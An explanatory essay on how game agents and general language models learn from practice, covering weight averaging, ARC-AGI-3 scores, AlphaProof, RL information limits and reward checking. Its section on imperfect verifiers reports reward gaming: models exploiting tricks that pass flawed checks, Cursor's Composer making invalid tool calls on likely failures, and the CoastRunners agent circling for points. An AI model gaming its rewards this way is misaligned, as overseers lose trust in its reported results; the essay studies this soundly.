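Pooling is harder when the copies do different work. Suppose 1,000 copies of the coding assistant work for 1,000 shops, and 600 of the shops store prices in cents while 400 store them in dollars. If nothing in the code shows which unit a shop uses, the averaged update teaches the model to assume cents, which is wrong for the other 400. If the code contains a name such as "price_cents", the model can learn to look for it, which helps every shop. Experience from many jobs therefore combines well when the lesson holds everywhere or when the model can tell which case applies. OpenAI Five's copies never had this problem because they all played under the same rules.

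Cursor's customers all use Composer for programming, which removes much of the conflict. But coding habits in particular organisations differ from the average, so Jackson and colleagues are exploring separate versions for them. Such a version could learn the cents rule properly, but some of what one organisation taught its version would not reach the others.

Averaging weights works for copies that have each taken one training step from the same starting point, but it can fail badly for copies that have learned separately for a month. For example, a network might multiply its input by two weights in succession. One copy has learned the weights 1 and 6, another has learned 6 and 1, and both correctly multiply the input by 6. The averaged copy has weights 3.5 and 3.5, so it multiplies the input by 12.25. Cursor avoids this problem by sending records of everyone's work to one training system,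 as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's games.

For one model to learn every job in the economy, as Patel imagines, both difficulties would have to be solved. The copies would have to send back their records, and training on accounting work would have to avoid damaging what the model had learned from legal work. The twenty-fact experiment shows how much damage even unrelated sentences can do.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

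A company might keep its model fixed even if forgetting were solved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing a released model is the loss of its certification, not the computing required. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals strictly apply only to one exact set of weights. Cursor's automatic tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but weeks of work by people trying to provoke dangerous behaviour would not. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, also says that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning.

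*RADE* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a system keeps new information in memory and changes its weights only occasionally, for stable patterns, with tests to confirm that it keeps its old abilities. The paper argues that a system that updates often without remembering its earlier behaviour is changing but "is not learning in the operational sense".

Approval is just as necessary when a model changes its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised its score on unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

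Malicious users are another risk. Transformer notes that they could easily teach a model to be racist if each piece of feedback changed its weights. Training on large batches of feedback dilutes any one person's influence, though a coordinated group could still have some.

Privacy is another reason to store what a model learns in notes rather than in its weights. *RADE* points out that people have recovered memorised training text from language models. A shop that leaves its provider can ask for its file of notes to be deleted, but the changes its sessions made to the weights are not stored separately, so they cannot be removed the same way. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found show that a model may retain a fact even when it fails to answer questions about it.

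Giving each customer separate weights would prevent leaks between customers, but it is expensive. A server has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, and it is much more efficient to read them once for a batch of many users' requests. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that individual weights would break up these batches. They would also require more storage. The base model for Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, so a thousand full copies would take up about a thousand. Adapters are far smaller (Transformer compares the size of one to a short phone video) but can't hold large changes in skill. According to the essay, companies will probably begin with updates computed offline and shared among many users, which is roughly what Cursor already does.

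## What happens when general models are put into games and formal proof?

A released language model learns mainly from its input, which works well for a fact such as a shop's pricing rule. Playing a game well takes more than facts, because the player has to act, see what happens and improve. Unfamiliar video games, chess and formal proof are therefore good tests of how far a general model can match a game agent's learning, and whether it can do so without changing its weights.

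### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and published only 25 of the 135 games so that developers could not train on the rest.

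The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores

S = (h / a)²

for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the total is

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15

Suppose a person needs 10 actions for every level. A model finishes the first level in 10, the second in 20 and the third in 40, and gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its total score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1875) / 15, or about 11%. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times as many actions on a level as a person needs. It also limits the extra credit a model can get for using fewer actions than a person.

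The human figure is the median among people who finished the level, and a game qualified for the benchmark if at least two out of ten people finished it. An average person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

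The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get the same score by finishing only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Before the full release, the leading system was StochasticGoose, a specialised convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning. It scored 12.58% in an early version of the benchmark, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), though the full version has many more games.

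General models overtook it within months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer ones from December.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
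| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different tests, although some coverage compared them, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard test, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

### What the model remembers between moves

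The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between actions. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses and did not change during play, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from memory.

In the standard harness, the model can see its past moves and any notes it wrote in its replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it also found that the oldest part of the record was dropped once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at every move from an incomplete record. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning. When the record gets too long, the model continues from a summary, as Composer does in long coding sessions.

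OpenAI tried both changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later also showed a large gap.

With good memory, Astra's score barely depended on reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including none. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. It scored higher there with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

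The newer results suggest that models are getting better at choosing what to write down. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost eight points in the standard harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with only its own notes and the record of play.

ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as a compact shorthand it made up for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Astra stored its new skill in text and software instead of in its weights.

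### Fewer actions than people needed

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, because it thought a model would need much more exploration even in games it could solve. But once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually finished in about as few actions as a person.

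Earlier game agents needed more play than people did. Rerun, for example, needed about 3,000 times as much as a Dota professional, whereas Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical person who finished the same level. A general model brings earlier knowledge to a new game, much as people do when they start Dota. But ARC-AGI-3 covers only the beginner stage, since its designers aimed for games that people can finish in about 20 minutes. The games are also fully predictable and have fixed goals.

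Astra's performance was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Some of what looks like learning during play may have been learned in training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. If OpenAI trained Astra on many small puzzle games, Astra would have started with general strategies for exploring them. It would still have had to discover the rules of each private game, which the foundation deliberately made different from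 the public ones.

The Provider Adapter probably doesn't include game-specific help, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Harnesses built for particular games can provide such help. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

*ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model's reasoning depends on already knowing the subject and on getting exact feedback. Astra's success with unfamiliar rules is evidence against the first part of that claim, unless it was trained on very similar games. However, Astra's memory lasts for only one game and its weights don't change between games, so playing 55 games at the same time doesn't make it any better at the fifty-sixth.

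### Chess is harder to pick up

Chess takes years to master, and general models have been surprisingly poor at it. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested a range of models on 3,500 questions at five levels of difficulty:

- **Rules:** listing the legal moves, or giving the position after up to 15 moves.
- **Patterns:** finding pins, forks and similar threats.
- **Tactics:** choosing the first move of the solution to a short puzzle.
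- **Judgement:** picking Stockfish's estimate of who is ahead, and by how much, from several options.
- **Commentary:** choosing the expert comment that fits the position.

The models had persistent weaknesses at all five levels, even though Wen and colleagues think the models' training data almost certainly included chess notation. Training on text about chess evidently did not enable them to track a board reliably, which AlphaZero's simulator did for it.

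These results are from October 2025, when no general model could make much progress in games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Newer models are probably better at chess too, but the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't show by how much. Wen and colleagues also describe public leaderboards that rate language models by their games against engines of known strength, which tests the models on whole games instead of single questions.

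The amount of experience involved is one obstacle to a general model becoming a strong chess player just by playing and remembering, as Astra did with its small games. If a game has 80 moves and each takes three tokens, an input window of 128,000 tokens holds about 530 games. AlphaZero's 44 million training games would fill more than 80,000 such windows. A summary would save space, but strong players rely on recognising a huge number of positions, and nobody can fit most of that knowledge into a page of notes.

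A much larger memory would not be enough, because the model must also be able to turn old games into better play. Language models learn to use their input mainly by predicting text, which rewards picking up facts and patterns from earlier pages. That training doesn't teach a model to become a master by reading a thousand of its own games. Reinforcement learning builds the skill gained from games into the weights, as AlphaGo Zero showed by playing strongly without search.

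This argument applies to current methods, and the comparison with AlphaZero probably makes the obstacle look larger than it is. Human masters need far fewer than 44 million games, so a model that learned from its input as well as a person learns from practice might also need far fewer. A model with access to a computer could also avoid the problem by writing a chess engine, much as Astra wrote a route-finder for the maze. The model and engine together would play well, but the model would have learned chess only in the sense that a programmer who writes out the rule for Nim has learned Nim.

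Developers who want a general model to play chess well can train it on chess, because the game has exact rules and a clear result. The skill would then be in the model's weights, but it would have come from more training rather than from experience in use.

### Changing the weights for one puzzle

Some systems do train while they are being used. In test-time training, a program adjusts its weights to fit the few examples that come with a puzzle, then answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this was the breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of the first ARC benchmark. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24% on a harder set, using test-time training, computer-generated puzzles and a model with only 4 billion weights.

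Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to "test-time adaptation", but that term can cover better memory as well as changes to the weights.

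### AlphaProof turns mathematics into a game

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, takes training during use much further. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learns much as AlphaZero did, with the proof-checking language Lean in place of the rules of chess. A position lists what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that carries out one step of a proof. Lean rejects invalid moves and works out the next position.

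Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts. A split into parts that need three and seven tactics scores −7, while a split into two parts that need five each scores −5, even though both take ten tactics in total. The system therefore learns to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's prover is a network with 3 billion weights. It first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs, and a tree search uses both. The search samples a limited number of whole tactics, and more at promising points, whereas DeepSeek's tree search had to choose among tokens.

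Chess always starts from the same position, but a prover needs a large supply of different problems. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on its first try. Even a wrong translation is a precise statement, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

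The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then used for its main training. Preparing the rough equivalent of a game's rules and starting positions can therefore take more compute than learning to play it. AlphaZero used about 1,900 TPU-days, on much older chips, to generate its chess games.

### Days of practice for a single proof

After this training, AlphaProof can attempt a new problem by searching with fixed weights. If that fails, it can train further on that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions and possible steps toward a proof, and bases new variants on promising ones. A copy of the prover then trains on the variants and the original problem by reinforcement learning, and its weights change whenever it finds a proof or disproof.

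Hubert and colleagues tested both approaches on problems kept out of the training data. The table shows the percentage solved and the average computation per problem.

| Approach | Computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | Putnam, a university competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, fixed weights | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
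| Search, fixed weights | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search, so the higher scores can't be credited entirely to the change in weights. As a rough comparison, each tenfold increase in computing between the two searches added about 4.1 points on the Olympiad problems and 4.5 on the Putnam. From the longer search to the longest training, each tenfold increase added about 4.9 and 5.6. If a longer search had kept improving at the same rate, training on variants would have been only slightly better. Searches often gain less as they get longer, which would make the advantage of training larger, but only a search with 500 TPU-days per problem could settle this.

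At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It trained on variants of each problem for two to three days. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised system, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

People and a general model did part of the work. Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand. For each problem that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof then quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest.

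AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. It was also weak at combinatorics in the larger test, solving 20.3% of those problems after training on variants, compared with 72.6% in algebra. The translator was also much worse at combinatorics than at algebra, so poorer practice material may be part of the reason.

AlphaProof combines generality with game-style learning by connecting two networks. Gemini, the general network, translates problems, guesses answers and writes variants, and its weights don't change while AlphaProof works on a problem. The prover can only write proofs in Lean, but a copy of it learns by practicing on the variants. Researchers can train one copy for many problems at once by putting all the variants into one training set. The published method doesn't include a way to transfer what the copy learned back to the original prover, so each new set of hard problems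 starts from the same weights.

SGS, the 2026 theorem prover from Bailey and colleagues, applies a similar idea on a much smaller scale. Hubert and colleagues say that the training AlphaProof needs is probably beyond most academic groups. They add that research mathematics would be harder still because it requires new concepts as well as proofs.

General models have since been credited with research results of their own. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines. If Sol's weights stayed fixed while it worked, as a released model's normally do, a model can sometimes solve a difficult mathematical problem without retraining itself for it.

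## What do games provide that most other work does not?

AlphaProof could practise on a single problem for days because Lean checked every attempt and a failed proof used only computing time. Most work is harder to practise. In OpenAI's paper on its Dota agent, Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any "zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that computers can simulate in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances. These conditions are a good guide to what other work lacks.

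The claim was tested in only one environment, Dota, but the conditions it sets are clear. A zero-sum contest provides an opponent and an undisputed winner, and simulation provides as much experience as the hardware can run. Dota games also ended within about two hours and harmed nobody when lost, two conditions the claim leaves out.

| Condition | Chess | Fixing a software bug | Testing a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
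| Cheap, accurate simulator | The rules, as a short program | A copy of the codebase | None that can replace patients |
| Short attempt | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Often years |
| Exact score | Win, draw or loss | Tests, which may miss mistakes | A statistical result from many patients |
| Opponent of matching strength | A copy of the player | None | None |
| Harmless failure | Yes | Yes, on a separate machine | No |

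Money alone would close some of these gaps. Others exist because nobody has yet built what is missing, and a few are inherent in the work.

### What more copies can speed up

A chess game of 80 moves, at 40 milliseconds a move, takes AlphaZero 3.2 seconds. A software task may take hours and a drug trial years, and running more copies does not shorten any single attempt. Training also proceeds in rounds, because the learner has to try out what it learned from the previous round. If training needs E attempts spread over U rounds, each attempt takes time T, and N copies work at once, the total is roughly

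time = T × max(E / N, U)

As long as E/N is the larger term, doubling the number of copies halves the time. Once all the attempts in a round run at the same time, adding more copies doesn't reduce the time further.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in 650 rounds of 8,192. Other work would need different numbers, but applying these to attempts of different lengths shows the effect of delay:

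| Attempt | Length | With one copy | With 8,192 copies or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | 3.2 seconds | 197 days | 35 minutes |
| Coding session | 10 minutes | 101 years | 4.5 days |
| Long software task | 8 hours | 4,900 years | 7 months |
| Drug trial | 3 years | 16 million years | 1,950 years |

A developer could use fewer, larger rounds. In OpenAI's early-training experiment, a batch eight times larger reduced the number of updates by a factor of 2.5. At that rate, cutting 1,950 years to about 20 would take rounds some 35,000 times larger, or more than 280 million drug trials at once. The benefit of larger batches seemed to grow later in training, but no plausible improvement would make this practical. Each trial also needs patients, so a developer can't add trials just by copying a program.

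Getting feedback before the end of an attempt helps more. OpenAI Five's developers controlled how far ahead the agent looked for the consequences of an action, using the formula

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number just below 1. With γ at 0.9993, the horizon H is about three minutes, while a game lasts about 45. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it won more often. Even so, OpenAI Five learned mostly from consequences that appeared within minutes.

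Medical researchers do something similar when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. But the early measure may mislead them, because a drug can improve it without preventing the disease.

Attempts can also get shorter as models improve, if the model spends most of the time writing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The main obstacle in long software tasks is therefore their cost, which is falling. The delay in a drug trial comes from the human body, so only a simulator that runs faster than the body could remove it.

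### How much a result can teach

A result that the learner could have predicted teaches it little. Information theory measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a share p of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. (This H is unrelated to the time horizon above.)

| Share of attempts that succeed | Bits per result |
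|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

A model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits of information per attempt, so turning a fairly reliable skill into a very reliable one is slow.

AlphaZero gets more than the result of the game because its search supplies a target at every move. In the invented position with the knight sacrifice, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search changed them to 0.0875, 0.0375 and 0.875. The usual measure of the difference is

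Σ π · log₂(π / p)

where π is the search's probability for a move and p the network's. It comes to about 2.4 bits for that one position, more than a pass-or-fail result can carry for a whole attempt. Most positions would yield less, because the search usually agrees more closely with the network.

The search gets these bits by working out some of the consequences of the rules, which already determine where every line of play leads, so no information comes from the outside world. Searching this way requires a simulator that can return to a position and try another move. Some work outside games allows this. For example, a programmer can restore a saved copy of a virtual machine. But nobody can return to an earlier point in a real negotiation to find out whether a lower offer would have worked.

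### Ord's argument that the method is wasteful

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this kind of reasoning to language models. When a model learns to predict text, it learns something from every token. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that already predicts well gains only about 3 bits per token. When the same model learns from pass-or-fail rewards, it may write 10,000 tokens to gain at most one bit. Ord guesses that it would write a million tokens on the longest tasks models could then manage. He concludes that training on such rewards reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

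Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either kind of training. A developer can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And one bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a message board comment.

Reinforcement learning had nevertheless produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess was that it teaches narrow skills very well but adds little breadth. DeepMind's Go agent, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. Ord therefore expected the shift toward reinforcement learning to produce fewer unexpected abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which nobody had specifically trained.

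### Why a few bits can be enough

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits about the test used to choose it, so picking the best of eight training runs adds at most three bits. The improvement can still be large, because even one bit can be enough to select a perfect model over a poor one.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts bits the same way as Ord but uses the count to predict that reinforcement learning needs to change very little in a model. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for the model has about 3 million weights, so it should have plenty of room, and it did learn as well as a model in which all the weights could change. By the same count,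 R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold from 5.3 million attempts that supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, roughly the size of a novel in plain text.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number adjusts many of the model's weights at once, in a fixed pattern. The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model scored 76% before this training.

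| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Imitating worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation needs more capacity because a worked solution does not show which of its features matter. For example, a solution might convert minutes to hours, use short sentences and end with "So the answer is 12." A model that imitates it has to learn the style along with the conversion. A model that learns from rewards writes many solutions of its own. Those that convert the units succeed more often, whatever their style, so the effects of style cancel out over many attempts.

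*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, explains the success of reinforcement learning in a similar way. Predicting text supplies many bits, but few of them concern the task the developer cares about, whereas all the bits from a reward do. The essay accepts that rewards supply few bits, and argues that these are enough only when a strong model needs a small change, and that nobody could teach a model language from scratch this way.

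The same scarcity helps explain why game agents that start from random weights need so much practice. The essay is less convincing when it contrasts language models, which are very sensitive to stale data, with older agents, which it says were not. Agents that learned Atari games from stored records of earlier play did tolerate stale data, but it slowed OpenAI Five's training badly.

The experiments with small adapters show that a few bits can greatly improve a skill the model nearly has. Some of the gain on GSM8K may have come easily because Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. Thinking Machines used Llama partly to avoid this complication. But all these tests were in mathematics, so they leave Ord's concern about breadth unresolved. In an experiment by Molfetta and colleagues, lessons from board games improved a model's mathematics, which is some evidence that skills can spread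 further than Ord expected.

The returns to reinforcement learning may also diminish quickly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare spending more computing power on reinforcement learning with spending it on letting a model think longer. He estimates that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. He expects such increases to become impractical soon.

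To produce this pattern, the compute needed per bit must rise during training, as it would if the model's attempts kept getting longer. If each bit always took 10,000 times as much compute, the developer would need more compute to begin with, but each further tenfold increase would still bring the usual gain. General models have improved a great deal since, but their public scores do not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

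### Practice at the right level

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the player wins about half of its decisive games at every stage of training, which is close to the most informative success rate. Lawsuits and computer security also have opponents, but most work, such as designing bridges, has none and doesn't get harder as the people doing it improve.

Developers can still choose tasks that the model solves about half the time, or have a model write such tasks. They can also raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour it will later practise. If mid-training raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, each result can carry nearly six times as much information. The lack of an opponent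 therefore mostly means more work for people, who have to prepare by hand what self-play supplies automatically.

### Scoring work that has no exact answer

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the result. It lists five properties that help:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
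- many checks can run at once
- the check closely tracks quality
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed

Chess has all but the last of these, and AlphaZero's search makes up for that. A drug trial gives a fairly objective result but takes years. A reader can judge a short essay in minutes, but good readers disagree, and more computing power would not settle their disagreement. Essays therefore have no exact score, even in principle, and a developer can only choose whose judgement to imitate.

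An automated check can be useful even if it makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies training with such checks. Suppose a check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 20% of good ones, at random. Good answers then score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so training still pushes the model toward good answers but needs more attempts.

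Errors that follow a pattern are much worse than random ones. Suppose a model correctly solves 30% of its problems, and the check passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A trick that always passes the check would raise that to 1, and the model needs to find the trick only a few times before training makes it common. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

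This happens in games too, if the score is not the real goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, rewarding it for points collected along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. AlphaZero could not do this because its reward was the result of the game.

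For work without reference answers, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) proposes replacing the exact check with a learned one. A common version gives a language model a list of written criteria. For a reply to a customer whose parcel is late, the list might be:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a new delivery date | +4 | yes | yes | yes, but invented |
| Explains how to get a refund | +3 | no | yes | yes |
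| Is polite | +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Promises something the shop does not offer | −4 | no | yes | no |
| Score out of 8 | | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Four separate judgements can provide up to four bits of information, compared with one for a pass or fail, and a developer can see why a reply lost points. But Reply C gets full marks for a date that the model made up. The grader can catch this only with access to the shop's records.

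In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models with criteria like these. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they reported relative gains of up to about 30% over training on a single overall score from a judge model. The result is encouraging, but HealthBench also uses a language model to apply written criteria, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that such graders score highly. Written criteria also helped the judges in Yu and colleagues' tests, but those judges were still far from reliable.

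### Practising where failure is harmless

If half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts failed, that would be more than 2.6 million failures. This is acceptable when a model is solving math problems or running code on a virtual machine, but not when it is treating patients or managing a company's accounts. Training for that kind of work needs a simulator, and where people cannot write one from known rules, a network may be able to learn one.

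DeepMind's MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, is the best-known early example of a board-game program that uses a learned simulator. One part of its network turns the current position into an internal summary. Another predicts how a move will change the summary and what reward it will bring, and a third suggests moves and forecasts the result. MuZero searches through these predictions as AlphaZero searches through positions, without consulting the rules during the search. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and also learned Atari games. But it learned to make its predictions by playing the real games millions of times. A learned simulator can reduce how much real experience a system needs, but the system still needs some.

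Small errors also build up. If a learned simulator gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, the chance that it gets n steps in a row right is 0.99ⁿ. That is 95% for five steps, 61% for 50 and less than 1% for 500. Training an agent in the simulator makes the problem worse, because it favours plans that do well there, including those that do well only because the simulator is wrong.

In September 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues described Dreamer 4, whose learned simulator stayed useful over much longer sequences of actions. The agent learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recorded human play, practised entirely inside those predictions, and then had to find diamonds in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It was the first agent to do this without practising in the game itself, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in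 a hundred. Minecraft has consistent rules and, unlike most jobs, thousands of hours of recordings that show every key a player pressed.

Cursor found that simulating people is harder than simulating their computers. Another language model can play a customer. τ²-bench, a 2025 test from the company Sierra, gives the simulated customer a problem such as a phone with no connection. The customer can take actions such as changing the phone's settings, and the test checks whether the phone works at the end. Models did much worse when they had to guide the customer than when they could take every step themselves, so the simulation tests a skill that ordinary coding practice does not.

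A model trained against a simulated customer could learn to handle the simulation better than it handles people. For instance, the simulated customer might patiently follow long instructions when a real one would hang up. Recordings of real conversations can make the simulation more realistic, but they only show how people responded to what somebody actually said. If the model invents a new way of explaining the problem, the simulator's prediction of how people would react can only be tested on real customers.

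## Is the obstacle to combining these advantages technical or fundamental?

Money can remove some obstacles to learning by practice, but not all of them. Language models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, and in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that a thousand copies of a model can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitations of such sites first, which takes a lot of labour, but they can pay for that labour. A drug trial takes years because the human body responds slowly, and more money doesn't make it respond faster.

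### Four kinds of obstacle

The coding assistant that misread an online shop's prices might fail to learn the shop's rule permanently for four different reasons:

| Kind of obstacle | Why the assistant doesn't learn that prices are in cents | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Its maker could train separate weights for every shop, but running them all would be too expensive | Money, engineering or cheaper hardware |
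| Missing method | Nobody knows how to add thousands of such rules to one set of weights without damaging the rest | A new idea |
| Limit of the design | Its weights are frozen, so it can use only as many rules as fit in its input | A different architecture or way of training |
| Limit of principle | Nothing it has seen reveals which unit this shop uses | Nothing, until some evidence arrives |

A "technical" obstacle is usually a cost or a missing method, but "fundamental" is more ambiguous. It can mean that today's language models will never do something or that no machine ever could.

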